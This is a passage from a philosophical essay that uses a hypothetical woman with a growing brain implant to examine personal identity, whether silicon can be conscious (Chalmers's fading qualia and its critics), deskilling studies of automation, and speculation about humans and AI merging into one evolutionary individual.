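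The mind Vinge describes loses nothing as it grows. If all of Ruth's memories survive among a million times as many others, every direct connection to her earlier self remains. It then matters whether her old memories and wishes still have any effect. Her wish to change a law might direct the whole system, or it might survive only as a stored record that the system never uses.

In *Humanity's End*, Agar's main objection to such growth concerns value. He opposes radical enhancement, which he defines as raising important human abilities far beyond what is currently possible for people. He argues that some experiences and ways of living are valuable to human beings because of the kind of creature humans are, and might mean nothing to a different kind. The enhanced Ruth might be right to find her marriage and campaigns tedious, but that doesn't mean the present Ruth should want to become someone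 who does.

A defender of enhancement might say that children become adults in the same way, and few adults regret that they no longer want what they wanted at five. But adults can tell a child something about what she will come to care about, and nobody could do this for Ruth. Chalmers thinks a person could survive even a complete overhaul of her cognitive system if it happened one component at a time, with reasonable psychological continuity at each stage. Even if he is right, Agar may also be right about the loss, so Ruth could survive the change and still have had good reason to refuse it.

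### A patient who lost her implant

There is a little evidence on how people feel about becoming partly mechanical. For *Embodiment and Estrangement* (2017), Gilbert, Cook and colleagues interviewed six of the fifteen Australians who had received an experimental implant for epilepsy. Electrodes on the surface of the brain recorded its activity, and a hand-held device warned the patient when a seizure was likely, so the patient could take medication or go somewhere safe.

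Patient 6 said the device felt like an alien at first, but later "it became me". She could bathe and bake safely, she slept better, and she felt she could do anything. The others didn't describe the device as part of themselves. Patient 1 gained confidence but didn't think he had changed as a person, and Patient 4 ignored the warnings. Patient 3 had always tried to pretend she didn't have epilepsy. The constant beeping made her feel ill all the time, and she became depressed.

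Patient 6 is apparently the woman in a later case report, *How I became myself after merging with a computer* (Gilbert, Ienca and Cook, 2023), which draws on interviews over six years. News reports name her as Rita Leggett. In an article excerpted on jmason.ie (2024), she says that she and the device "became one". Its manufacturer ran out of money in 2013, and surgeons removed the device. *Non-voluntary BCI explantation* (Cassinadri and Ienca, 2024) describes the removal as non-voluntary, though accounts differ on whether she finally agreed to it. She suffered lasting distress. *Consent in flux* (Zhao and Lin, 2026) quotes her as saying she had lost "a part of me" that nothing could ever replace.

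The Fort Worth Star-Telegram reported that she had felt like a new person with the implant, and that this person was gone when it came out. But she grieved, remembered living with the device and wanted it back, so her memories and wishes had continued through the removal. A psychological theorist would therefore say that this profound change happened to one person, and that the removal did not literally kill anyone. An animalist would agree. Zhao and Lin argue that such a change can be great enough to weaken the authority of a patient's original consent to removal, even if she has not become numerically someone else.

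One case can show that a device can come to feel like part of someone and that losing it can do lasting harm, but not how often this happens. Patient 3's experience was nearly the opposite. The case also can't show that the implant was part of Leggett's mind, since people can grieve for a house as if it were part of them. The device gave her warnings, which changed what she dared to do, but it did none of her remembering or deciding.

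Leggett's loss was also the reverse of Ruth's. She lost the machine part, kept her brain, and could say afterwards what was missing. If Ruth's brain died, only the machine would be left to describe the loss, and it might not know what the brain had contributed.

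## Whether experience survives replacement

The conclusions drawn about Ruth from the theories of survival depend on the assumption that artificial parts can be conscious. If they can't, her machine would go on writing letters and reporting that it felt fine after the stroke, but it would feel nothing. Before the stroke, even if her brain added nothing to the letters, it would have been the only part of the system that could enjoy a victory or dread a defeat. If it did add nothing, the office could have removed it without any loss of performance. But on the common view that only conscious beings can be well or badly off, nobody in the system would then have been able to benefit.

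Bostrom's mindless outsourcers raise the same worry about a whole society. In her interview with Horgan, Schneider argues that if chips can't support consciousness, people who want to stay conscious can put only so many of them in their heads, so consciousness may be a "design ceiling" on human augmentation. AI systems would have no such ceiling, and the most intelligent things on Earth might not be conscious.

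### Fading and dancing qualia

In *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, Chalmers (1995) argues that replacing neurons with chips would not change experience if the chips did exactly what the neurons did. Qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as the look of red or the throb of a headache. A system's functional organisation is the pattern of cause and effect among its parts: how many there are, which states each can be in, and how those states depend on earlier states and on input. Chalmers holds that two systems have the same experiences if they share this organisation in enough detail to determine everything they would do. He means this as a law of nature, and accepts that a duplicate that feels nothing is conceivable.

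Suppose that a silicon duplicate of Ruth would feel nothing. Surgeons replace one of her neurons with a chip that converts the incoming electrical and chemical signals into digital ones, computes the neuron's response and converts it back. As they replace neighbouring neurons, the chips can communicate directly with each other, so only the edge of the silicon region needs converters. Ruth's behaviour never changes. She is conscious at the start and, by supposition, not at the end, so her experience must either stop suddenly or fade.

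If a person's experience stopped suddenly as chips replaced her neurons one by one, a single neuron would make the difference between full experience and none. Surgeons could turn her experience on and off by switching between that neuron and its chip. Chalmers finds this close to bizarre, because no known fundamental law contains such a jump.

To show what fading would involve, Chalmers imagines Joe, whose brain is about half silicon, at a basketball game. Joe exclaims at the bright red and yellow uniforms and complains about the noise and his throbbing headache, but he experiences only pale pink, a distant rumble and a mild twinge. People also lose experience when they doze off, but their ability to function fades with it. Joe is alert, rational and paying attention, yet he is wrong about nearly everything he feels. Chalmers thinks it much more plausible that Joe's experience is as vivid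 as he says. If so, experience doesn't fade during the replacement, and the complete silicon duplicate is conscious too.

Parfit's Garbo cases don't undermine this argument, although both proceed by small steps. Chalmers allows that experience might decline along a continuum, but rejects the decline because of what Joe would be like partway through.

A duplicate might still see blue where Ruth sees red, so Chalmers divides the replacement into ten stages. Red and blue are too different for ten unnoticeable changes to connect them, so at least one stage must make a difference that a person could notice. Surgeons install the silicon circuit for that stage in Ruth's head as a backup, with a switch between it and her own tissue. The switch resembles the one between Yorick and Hubert in Dennett's story, but it affects no more than a tenth of the brain. When the surgeons flip it back and forth,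 an apple on her desk changes between red and blue in her experience. Yet she notices nothing, because the rest of her brain works just as it would have if nobody had touched the switch.

Chalmers finds these "dancing qualia" even harder to believe in than fading qualia. He adds that the molecules in everyone's brain change constantly while their function stays the same. If experience depended on such details, everyone's qualia might be dancing all the time.

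### What a patient could fail to notice

John Searle described the same operation differently in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), in a passage that Chalmers quotes. As silicon replaces more of the patient's brain, she finds that her conscious experience is shrinking and that she has lost control of her behaviour. Doctors hold up a red object and ask what she sees. She wants to cry out that she is going blind, but she hears her own voice say, "I see a red object in front of me." Eventually her experience shrinks to nothing without any observer being able to tell.

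Unlike Joe, Searle's patient is right about her experience, but she can't act on what she knows. Chalmers replies that nothing in her head could hold this knowledge, because her remaining neurons are doing exactly what they would do in a healthy person calmly looking at a red object. Her horror would correspond to nothing in the neurons, and Searle would hardly want to attribute it to the chips. The trapped mind in Dennett's story is easier to believe in because it has a whole brain or computer of its own. Chalmers's reply seems decisive unless thoughts can occur without any physical basis.

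The argument is less effective against the possibility that experience changes without the patient ever finding out. Introspection is a brain process that depends on signals from other parts of the brain. Schwitzgebel (2010), in *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge*, points out that if the front of the brain receives the same signals before and after the switch, it is not at all absurd that introspection would miss a real change.

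People with Anton syndrome, who are blind but insist that they can see, make mistakes as large as Joe's. Chalmers answers that their reasoning is impaired, whereas Joe's works perfectly. The philosopher Ned Block objects that Joe's introspection is failing badly, which looks like an impairment. Calling Joe healthy because his functional organisation is intact means assuming that only function matters, which is the point in dispute.

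*How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument* (Mogensen, 2025) tries to avoid both sudden and fading qualia without questioning introspection. It compares Joe, whose neurons are being replaced by chips, to a bronze statue of Aristotle whose admirers replace the bronze with gold, a tiny piece at a time. It becomes less and less clear whether the statue is a bronze, but it never becomes a smaller or blurrier bronze. If an experience is a pattern of activity across a whole brain, then the pattern stays the same as chips replace neurons, but it becomes unclear whether it is still a pattern of *brain* activity. There is then no fact about whether Joe has the vivid experience, and he certainly has no other, such as a pale experience that he mistakes for a vivid one.

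This reply faces a problem if the surgeons replace all of Ruth's visual neurons first. It would then seem that she had lost her sight and kept her hearing, while still claiming to see. Mogensen has to deny this, so he holds that the parts of an experience are conscious only because they belong to a conscious whole. On that view, her sight and hearing become uncertain together. This holism is controversial, but Chalmers accepts a version of it himself, so he cannot easily object. Many people will find it harder to accept than holism that there could be no fact about whether somebody is in pain.

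Chalmers's argument makes it hard to deny that perfect duplicates are conscious, because anyone who does so must accept sudden jumps in experience, massive unnoticed error or indeterminate experience. He never claimed that it was a proof, and someone with strong independent reasons to think that consciousness is biological might reasonably accept one of those consequences.

### Added parts are not duplicates

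Even if Chalmers is right about replacement, his argument doesn't cover augmentation. The blog post *Digital people* stresses that the argument concerns only a silicon system that works and behaves exactly as the biological original did. Ruth's add-on does things that no part of her brain ever did. It doesn't take over from any original tissue, so surgeons can't ask whether her experience stays the same after the replacement.

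One could try to extend the argument by comparing the add-on with a graft grown from living neurons. Chalmers's principle implies that a silicon version with the same organisation as the graft would contribute equally to her experience, but that contribution might be zero. People born without a cerebellum are still conscious, so even living nerve tissue inside the skull may add little or nothing to what a person feels.

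An enlarged Ruth could therefore have the same experiences as before in a tiny part of the system, with an enormous unconscious calculator attached, or the calculator might have become part of her conscious mind. Both possibilities are compatible with the claim that functional duplicates preserve experience.

Chalmers's argument also doesn't cover a faster mind. The switch needs two circuits that run at the same speed, so it can't compare a neural circuit with one that is a thousand times faster. Chalmers acknowledges this loophole, though he thinks it would be arbitrary for a change of speed to alter experience when nothing else could. He may be right, but the loophole matters because the people who most want to replace their brains usually want to think faster too.

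### Whether neurons can have duplicates

Functional duplicates may also be impossible to make. In *Nervous Systems, Functionalism, and Artificial Minds*, Godfrey-Smith (2023) argues that the idea of a perfect duplicate makes little sense, because functional similarity comes in degrees. A chip that takes a millisecond longer than a neuron does something slightly different. One such difference hardly matters, but if surgeons replace billions of neurons, the differences accumulate in the patient's brain and behaviour, and her experience might change: "First a little, then a lot".

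Chalmers argues convincingly that a chip need not match a neuron's every single response exactly. Neurons are noisy, so the same neuron might fire a little earlier or later on another occasion, and a chip whose response falls within this range does only what the neuron might have done. Godfrey-Smith replies that neurons also change through use, and never respond to the same stimulus twice in quite the same way. A chip that matched a neuron today would have to change as the neuron would have over the following years, or their responses would diverge.

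The philosopher Rosa Cao, whom Godfrey-Smith credits with changing his mind on the subject, gives detailed biological reasons for doubt. In *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism*, Cao (2022) argues that what a part does limits what it can be made of. Engineers can make a cup from many materials because a cup does so little. In the brain, processing information and keeping cells alive are intertwined. Molecules that carry energy inside cells also serve as signals between them. Nitric oxide diffuses through tissue and affects neurons that have no direct connection to its source. Astrocytes, which are not neurons, help regulate the connections between neurons.

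Cao notes that simulating two proteins interacting for less than a millisecond takes a massive amount of computing. A neuron-sized chip that simulated everything inside a neuron in real time might therefore be physically impossible, even though the computation is possible in principle.

This objection does not refute Chalmers's principle, as Cao herself says. Chalmers had already accepted in 1995 that silicon duplicates might be impossible, in which case the principle would not apply to silicon. But the difference matters for Ruth because her surgeons would be installing approximate duplicates, and neither side can say how close an approximation has to be for her experience to survive.

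Cao's objection also does not show that approximate duplicates would feel nothing. Godfrey-Smith allows that a physically different system might still reproduce everything important. He doubts that present computers could do so because brains combine signals between particular cells with large-scale electrical rhythms, which he thinks help to produce a single point of view. He cites experiments by Martyna Grabowska, Bruno van Swinderen and colleagues, who showed fruit flies a large object and a small one that flickered at different rates, so that they could tell from the flicker in a fly's brain activity which object it was attending to. Flies normally prefer the larger object. When the researchers activated a reward circuit to make the small one more attractive, the flies attended to it more often, and a faster rhythm in their brains became synchronised with its flicker.

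The experiment links brain rhythms to attention in flies, which are very unlike humans. It can't show that the rhythms are necessary for experience, or that flies have experiences at all. But if Godfrey-Smith is right, chips that only passed messages to one another would lack something important. He thinks suitable hardware might not have to be alive, but it would have to resemble a nervous system more closely than current computers do.

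### Whether consciousness requires life

The neuroscientist Anil Seth ties consciousness to life in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025). A computer program can be separated from the machine that runs it, but Seth argues that what a brain does can't be separated from what it is. In his view, the brain's most basic task is to predict and regulate the state of the body, and this regulation continues down to the chemistry by which each cell maintains itself. He thinks feelings, and perhaps all experiences, grow out of that task. A computer could simulate the task without having any life to maintain, just as it can simulate a storm without producing rain. Seth presents this position as plausible, not proven. Godfrey-Smith's *Mind, Matter, and Metabolism* similarly aims to ground subjective experience in the activity of a metabolising organism.

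Someone who accepts Chalmers's argument can put a dilemma to Seth. If metabolism affects experience by changing how neurons signal, then a replacement part that reproduced those changes would preserve the experience. If metabolism matters in some other way, removing it could alter what a person feels without changing anything she says or thinks, so there could be people like Joe. Seth could choose the first option and agree with Cao that only living tissue will ever produce the same signals.

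In *Substrate Flexibility and the Copernican Principle of Consciousness*, Pober and Schwitzgebel answer the biological view differently. They accept that neurons probably have no silicon duplicates, but they think this matters only to whether *humanlike* consciousness needs a humanlike brain. They assume that at least a thousand species capable of complex communication and cooperation have evolved or will evolve in the observable universe, which requires only one technological civilisation for every billion galaxies. Such species would probably differ in their basic chemistry, and it would be suspiciously lucky for humans to have the only chemistry that supports consciousness.

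Pober and Schwitzgebel's conclusion seems reasonable, but Seth could accept it, because all thousand species would be alive. The argument counts against the view that consciousness requires Earth's chemistry, but leaves open whether it requires life. Pober and Schwitzgebel disagree about computers. Pober would assume that current chips can't support consciousness until someone gives a reason to think they can, while Schwitzgebel sees no good reason to draw the line there.

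Their distinction suggests an outcome that the fading argument leaves out, in which the system at the end of Ruth's operation might be conscious in a way nothing like hers. There would then be somebody for the system to benefit, but her husband could no longer assume that what used to please or hurt her still did.

### One mind or two

Joining a brain to a machine raises the question of how many minds there are, as well as which materials can support experience. Integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi proposed, gives an unusually definite answer to the question of number. It assigns every system a quantity called Φ (phi), roughly how much of the system's causal power over itself would disappear if one cut it at its weakest point. A pile of sand has almost none, because dividing it changes very little. According to the theory, a system is conscious only if its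 Φ is higher than that of any overlapping system, including its own parts and any larger system it belongs to.

Suppose Ruth's brain has a Φ of 100 and her machine, built from unusually brain-like hardware, has a Φ of 40. These figures are only illustrative, since nobody can calculate Φ for a real brain. With a slow implant between them, the combined system might score 5, because cutting the link would change little. The brain and the machine would be two separate minds, however well they worked together. They would remain separate until engineers improved the link enough for the combined system to score above 100. The combined system would then be the only conscious one, and Ruth's brain would no longer have an experience of its own.

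The theory therefore implies the sort of jump that Chalmers finds incredible, in which adding a few connections could turn two minds into one and removing them could restore the two. It also implies that colleagues couldn't tell how many minds were in Ruth's office by watching how smoothly the work went.

In integrated information theory, Φ depends on how a machine's physical parts affect one another, whatever program it runs. Defenders of the theory argue that ordinary computers have very little Φ, so a computer that simulated Ruth's brain perfectly would feel almost nothing, which is unwelcome news for anyone who hopes to be uploaded. Chalmers, by contrast, extends his argument to a single clerk who does the work of every neuron by updating written records. He thinks that system would have experiences too, provided it preserved the brain's causal organisation. If integrated information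 theory is right, a millionfold add-on made of ordinary processors would probably not become part of Ruth's consciousness, however fast the link.

The theory is one of the most disputed in the science of consciousness. In 2023 more than a hundred researchers signed an open letter calling it pseudoscience, partly because some of its implications are hard to test. Still, the theory clearly distinguishes a fast connection from a shared mind, and other theories need to explain that difference too.

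### Three proposed tests

Schneider hopes people will eventually find out whether chips can support consciousness, and in *Artificial You* (2019) she proposes a "chip test". Surgeons use a chip to replace a small part of the brain that seems to be involved in conscious experience, and the patient reports whether anything has changed. If part of the patient's visual experience disappears and no redesigned chip restores it, that would be some evidence that chips are the wrong material. If everything seems the same, the surgeons go on to replace other parts.

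A patient's report can't show whether experience survives replacement with a perfect duplicate, because her brain would produce the same report whatever she was experiencing. Chalmers predicted for this reason that the patient in his switch experiment would report an unchanging red. If a patient with an imperfect chip reported a loss of experience, the cause might be bad engineering rather than silicon. A long series of such reports, from patients whose chips passed every other test of function, would be stronger evidence that silicon was the cause.

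A successful test would persuade only people already inclined to trust the patients' reports. A sceptic who wouldn't believe a robot with a silicon brain that said it was conscious has little reason to believe a patient whose chips helped produce the same words. Pober and Schwitzgebel also think it reasonable to doubt what people say about their experience halfway through a replacement. The test could still help surgeons, since it would reveal any loss that patients could notice.

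The neuroscientist Masataka Watanabe proposes a test of machine consciousness that relies on the subject's own experience. He would connect an artificial hemisphere to one hemisphere of a living brain, through the fibres that normally link the two halves. Each hemisphere handles vision mainly for the opposite side, and patients seem to have two separate streams of visual experience after surgeons cut those fibres. If a person with one biological hemisphere and one artificial one saw both sides of the world as a single scene, Watanabe would conclude that the artificial hemisphere was conscious too.

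This test has an advantage over the chip test if the biological half gives the report, because everyone agrees that its tissue can be conscious. But that tissue might be producing the whole experience by itself, using information from an unconscious machine, just as a person's eyes send her information about both sides of a room without themselves being conscious. To rule this out, experimenters would have to show that too little detail crossed the connection for the biological half to construct the other side of the scene. Introspection could also be mistaken, since someone could believe that she saw a complete scene when she didn't.

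A proposal from an online forum describes a test for implants that have grown gradually, like Ruth's. Doctors would sedate the brain with propofol, which has no effect on electronics, and see what the implant still did. The sedated person couldn't speak, but the implant could send messages. According to the proposal, if the implant reported that the person's experience had hardly changed, this would show that most of their consciousness was already in the implant, so it would be safe to let the brain die.

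If the implant drafted letters overnight as good as Ruth's usual ones, the test would show her office that her brain added little to them. It could also show whether her memories and plans had spread into the machine, which matters on a psychological theory of survival. But an implant that felt nothing could send the same reassuring messages. Ruth might even remember the night when she woke up, but the implant could have stored a record that became a conscious memory only when her brain read it. And if something was conscious while she slept, it might have been a second mind that had been there for years.

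Failure would be just as hard to interpret. An implant that stopped responding might need input from the brain, as one hemisphere might struggle without the other, and still contribute to her experience when both were working. Integrated information theory also implies that a machine with no experience of its own while it was part of a larger conscious whole could become separately conscious once sedation suppressed the brain's activity, in which case doctors would be questioning a mind that hadn't existed before they gave her the drug.

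## How humans and machines come to need each other

If Ruth's implant stopped working whenever doctors sedated her brain, it would need her brain to function. After thirty years with the implant, her brain might need it just as much. Biologists call dependence obligate when a partner can no longer live or function without the other. Licklider's fig tree and its pollinating insect depend on each other in this way.

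Obligate dependence can also run one way. A tapeworm dies without a host, but the host is better off without the tapeworm. So even if people become unable to manage without machines, the machines may not need people. At present, machines depend on people more than people depend on machines. The evolutionary biologist Paul Rainey points out in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (2023) that AI devices have depended on people from the start, while people don't yet depend fully on the devices. Machines could become less dependent if they came to supply their own power, parts and data, and people could become more dependent if they lost the ability to do what they had delegated.

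### Losing a skill by delegating it

In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described how this happens in industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automate a process partly because they think human operators are unreliable. But they leave the operators the tasks they can't work out how to automate, as Licklider had also noticed. The operators usually have to watch the automatic controls and take over when something goes wrong.

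An operator can take over from an automatic system only if she can run the process by hand, and she keeps that ability only by using it. Bainbridge noted that movements lose their fine timing without practice, and that people recall knowledge less easily if they seldom need it. An operator also needs to know what the plant has been doing. Operators who ran plants by hand used to come in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for this, but an operator responding to an alarm has no such time to prepare. Alarms also tend to go off when the plant is behaving strangely, and the operator then needs more skill than usual. Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable automatic systems might need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice.

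She also saw that the problem would get worse with time. The first people to supervise an automated plant have usually run it by hand and can draw on that experience, but their successors will not have it.

Ruth's office could have this problem even if its software never broke down. When the software got one statute in ten wrong and Ruth caught 60 per cent of the errors, she improved the results as long as she overturned fewer than one right answer in 15. If she gets out of practice and catches only 30 per cent, the limit becomes one in 30. Her corrections may then do more harm than good. If they do, the office sends her fewer letters to check, and she gets even less practice. Her marginal contribution can therefore fall even though the software hasn't improved.

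### Recent studies of skill

Evidence that experienced people lose skills to AI comes mainly from Polish hospitals. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 doctors who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The doctors examined the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. At the end of 2021, their four centres introduced software that marks suspicious growths on the screen, and used it on some days but not others. The researchers compared examinations done without the software in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients before (28.4 per cent) and in 145 of 648 after (22.4 per cent).

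The software may not have caused the fall of six percentage points in three months, because the study was observational and other things changed too. Venet Osmani, who studies clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, pointed out that the number of examinations nearly doubled, from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been tired or rushed. Even with the software, the detection rate was 25.3 per cent, lower than before anyone had it. The doctors may have become too much worse for the software to make up for it, but a heavier workload or a different mix of patients seems at least as likely. Adjusting for the patients' age and sex didn't remove the difference.

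Other experiments study people who never acquire a skill because a machine uses it for them. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, Bastani and colleagues (2025) had nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school practise maths after a lesson. The students used either their books and notes alone, an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, or a tutoring version that gave hints written with teachers' help and withheld the answers. They all then took an exam without AI. The chatbot raised scores on the practice problems by 48 per cent and the tutor by 127 per cent. But on the exam, students who had used the chatbot scored 17 per cent lower than those who had practised without AI, though they didn't think they had learned less. Students who had used the tutor did about as well as those who had practised without AI.

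The exam came right after the practice, and the experiment covered only four sessions in 2023. The chatbot got the practice problems right only about half the time. A current model would rarely get them wrong, but a student who copied its answers still wouldn't learn any more.

Adults learning at work can have the same trouble. In a 2026 study for the AI company Anthropic, *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library that was new to them. Half had an AI assistant. All of them then took a quiz on the library. Those with the assistant averaged 50 per cent, compared with 67 per cent for the others, and the gap was widest on questions about finding faults in code. The group with the assistant finished the tasks about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance. Programmers without the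 assistant ran into more errors and had to fix them, which is probably how they learned to find faults.

Scores varied widely with how programmers used the assistant. Those who had it write the code, or kept asking it to repair the code, scored below 40 per cent on the quiz. Those who asked it only about concepts, or had it explain the code it had written, scored 65 per cent or more. Each group had only a few people, and they chose their own methods, so the better learners may have been more curious to begin with. The quiz again came immediately after the task.

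These studies show that good work with a machine is poor evidence of what someone could do without it. None of them shows a lasting loss of ability. Nobody has reported whether the Polish doctors recovered when they worked without the software for longer, and a student who does badly in one exam can study the topic again.

People can also gain skill from machines. In *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (Kestin, Miller and colleagues, 2025), 194 Harvard physics students took one lesson with an AI tutor and another in a well-run class. They learned more than twice as much from the tutor, in less time. Like the Turkish tutor, it was designed to make students do the thinking. This study too measured learning right after the lessons, and it covered only two lessons.

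*Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) used a program that plays the board game Go to judge 5.8 million moves that professionals had played between 1950 and 2021. The quality of play had barely changed for decades, but it rose after a program beat one of the world's best players in 2016. Professionals also began to play more moves that nobody had tried before.

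Go professionals study with programs, but their income depends on playing without them. Ruth has no such reason to stay in practice. As long as the letters are good, nobody at her office asks what she could write by herself. Airlines and hospitals can require practice without automation, though this takes time and may lead to worse results for some patients. An office that competes with others will be tempted to skip such practice.

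Losing a skill doesn't always create obligate dependence, even when everyone has lost it. Few people can work out a square root by hand, but anyone who needed to could learn from a book in an afternoon. Dependence is much harder to reverse when the books are out of date, the teachers have retired and the machine uses methods that nobody ever knew. It can also arise without any loss of skill. Erisman, Sutton and colleagues (2008) estimated in *How a century of ammonia synthesis changed the world* that industrial nitrogen fertiliser fed 48 per cent of the world's population. Farmers know how to grow food without it, but they couldn't grow enough for everyone now alive. If AI came to run farms and hospitals for a population that older methods couldn't support, people would need it even if they still knew those methods.

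### How a bacterium became part of a cell

Some biologists think that growing dependence could eventually turn people and machines into parts of a single organism-like unit. They compare this to the major transitions in individuality, in which things that used to reproduce separately became parts of a larger thing that reproduces as a whole. For example, genes joined into chromosomes, and single cells formed animals and plants. The partners in some transitions are relatives that stay together, like the cells of a body, while in others they are unrelated, as people and machines would be.

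The most useful precedent is the mitochondrion, the part of the cell that provides most of the energy in most complex organisms. It descends from a free-living bacterium that joined with an archaeon, another kind of microbe. The bacterium either invaded the archaeon or was swallowed by it. Afterwards their survival was linked, because the archaeon's descendants inherited the bacterium when the cell divided.

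*The curious case of vanishing mitochondria* (Karnkowska and Hampl, 2016) reports that as a bacterium turned into the mitochondrion, between 1,000 and 3,000 of its genes disappeared or moved to the host's genome. The cell's nucleus now holds the instructions for most mitochondrial proteins. The cell makes these proteins outside the mitochondrion, many of them with a signal that directs them to it, and they enter through special channels. Once the nucleus provided a protein, the mitochondrion could lose its own gene for it without harm. After enough losses, it could no longer live outside the cell.

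A mitochondrion's loss of genes resembles what happens to a skill that someone delegates, except that all the mitochondrion's descendants lack those genes too. If Ruth forgot how to write a letter, her children could still learn.

### Why dependence is not enough

Two partners can need each other completely without becoming one evolutionary individual. Natural selection acts on human-machine pairs as units only if the pairs vary, some leave more new pairs than others, and the new pairs resemble the ones they came from. Suppose Ruth and her assistant work together so well that she can raise four children, while most people raise two. The partnership can spread if each child receives a copy of Ruth's assistant, with everything it has learned from her, but not if the children receive assistants at random, because the new pairs would not inherit what made the original pair successful.

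Rainey uses an experiment with bacteria to show how such selection can begin. Each of 60 small wells held equal numbers of red and green bacteria, so that the mixture looked yellow. Every 48 hours, the experimenters kept the 30 communities closest to yellow and used two samples of about a hundred cells from each to start the next 60. Both kinds survived under this selection, but when the experimenters chose the 30 communities at random, the faster-growing green bacteria had taken over all of them after 35 rounds.

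A rule imposed from outside can preserve a partnership that would otherwise collapse. Rainey expects that if the selection continued, the bacteria would evolve ways to keep the balance themselves and no longer need the rule. Mathematical models support this, but the 35 rounds show only the effect of the rule.

He imagines a law requiring every child to be given a device with the contents of their parents' devices. Parents already do something like this when they hand down a phone with its apps and subscriptions. He argues that the law would be enough to make each person and their device together a unit of selection, and that selection would quickly make people dependent on their devices. He calls a transition of this kind "imminently realizable", but he also worries that a government or religious group could alter what the devices pass on.

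The speed seems doubtful. If a human generation lasts about 25 years, 35 rounds would take nearly nine centuries, while companies replace AI models every few months. Ruth's daughter could also swap her mother's assistant for a better one, and the pair would no longer inherit its character. The law would have to forbid this, or at least require that the old assistant's contents shape the new one. People could also become dependent simply by getting out of practice, long before selection changed anyone's genes.

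### Three routes to a shared lineage

Rainey and the biologist Michael Hochberg brought the idea to a wider audience in 2025 with an opinion article in the journal *PNAS*. Its opening, reprinted in Bownds's *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (2025), describes an AI system that spreads through a society's institutions and learns from people while it shapes them. The system doesn't reproduce, but it persists because it coordinates people well. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025) lists as early signs AI's influence on who people marry and which jobs they get, and people's growing reliance on AI for memory and decisions. In the future Rainey and Hochberg imagine, humans might provide reproduction and energy, while AI served as the centre for information. The Santa Fe Institute's *Could humans and AI become a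 new kind of evolutionary individual?* (2025) summarises the possible result as people becoming subcomponents of an entity that AI coordinates.

An AI system that never reproduces can't have descendants, with or without people, so it is unclear in what sense this entity would evolve by natural selection. Rainey takes up the difficulty in *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (2026). He calls a transition autogenic if one of the partners originated inside the other's lineage, as AI did when people built it. Living things often produce something new that then affects their own evolution, such as an extra copy of a gene, or language. It usually remains part of them or depends on them. But some cancers in dogs, Tasmanian devils and shellfish have spread from one animal to another and become separate lineages that evolve by themselves. Rainey considers three routes by which AI might go further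 and join with people:

| Route | What reproduces | Does it create lineages of human-AI composites? |
|---|---|---|
| Lasting AI infrastructure | Only the people; engineers retrain and update the AI | No |
| AI that replicates | People and AI systems, at first separately | Yes, if the two become reliably coupled |
| AI that children inherit | People, each with an AI derived from their parents' | Yes |

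Present language models are closest to the infrastructure. They change a great deal, but engineers make the changes, and no particular person inherits a model. The models could still favour people who work well with AI, and Rainey thinks this might prepare the way for a transition. If institutions let people have children only in combination with a particular AI system, that would be a borderline case. He considers inherited AI the clearest candidate for an autogenic transition, because each family's combination of people and AI could then vary, reproduce and resemble its parents.

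Rainey adds a business example that seems more realistic because it doesn't depend on human generations passing. Businesses compete, but they don't usually have offspring that resemble them. This could change if a company stored all its routines, training and decisions in an AI system that it could copy. Ruth's office might open a second office by copying its software and hiring people nearby, and the more successful of the two might be copied again. Rainey expects such companies to hire and keep people who comply with the system.

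Each new office in this lineage would inherit the machine part but recruit someone from outside to do Ruth's job. Competition between offices would therefore favour software that can work with whichever people are available, or with fewer of them. It would not help preserve a place for any particular person, and it might well favour offices that found a way to do without people.

Rainey's new paper is more cautious than his 2023 claim. He calls the analysis speculative, and the Max Planck Society's *When does a tool become part of an individual?* (2026) says that the paper doesn't predict a transition. Researchers will discuss the subject at a workshop in Plön, Germany, in November 2026, according to the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's version of the announcement.

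An evolutionary individual also needn't have a mind of its own. A hive of bees varies, reproduces and passes on its features, but the individual bees do whatever thinking takes place. So even if Ruth and her machine became a single evolutionary individual, that wouldn't settle whether they were one mind or two. In *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration* (2026), Edward Ruoyang Shi asks what further organisation a human-AI composite would need to be a cognitive individual.

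### A cell that lost its mitochondria

Rainey warns that the lineage that starts a transition need not end up in control, and that people could be left in the mitochondrion's position, "relegated to an essential but subordinate role". The mitochondrion gave up its independence, but more than a billion years later it is still in nearly every complex cell. That might give limited comfort to people who hope to stay relevant by merging with machines.

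But the role may not stay essential. *A Eukaryote without a Mitochondrial Organelle* (Karnkowska, Vacek and colleagues, 2016) describes *Monocercomonoides*, a single-celled organism that has no mitochondria, although its ancestors had them. It is otherwise a typical complex cell.

*Monocercomonoides* lost its mitochondria in stages. Mitochondria can't produce energy in the usual way where there is little oxygen, as in an animal's gut. Many microbes that live in such places get energy by other means but keep a shrunken version of the organelle. Most of them need it to assemble clusters of iron and sulphur, which certain proteins in every cell require. The ancestors of *Monocercomonoides* picked up genes from other microbes for a different way of making the clusters outside the mitochondrion, so they no longer needed the organelle for anything essential.

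Karnkowska and Hampl have some evidence that the substitute came before the loss. A free-living relative, *Paratrimastix*, also has the borrowed genes and lacks the usual mitochondrial method, but it still has a shrunken organelle that helps process amino acids. The two organisms' common ancestor therefore probably had the substitute while it still had the organelle.

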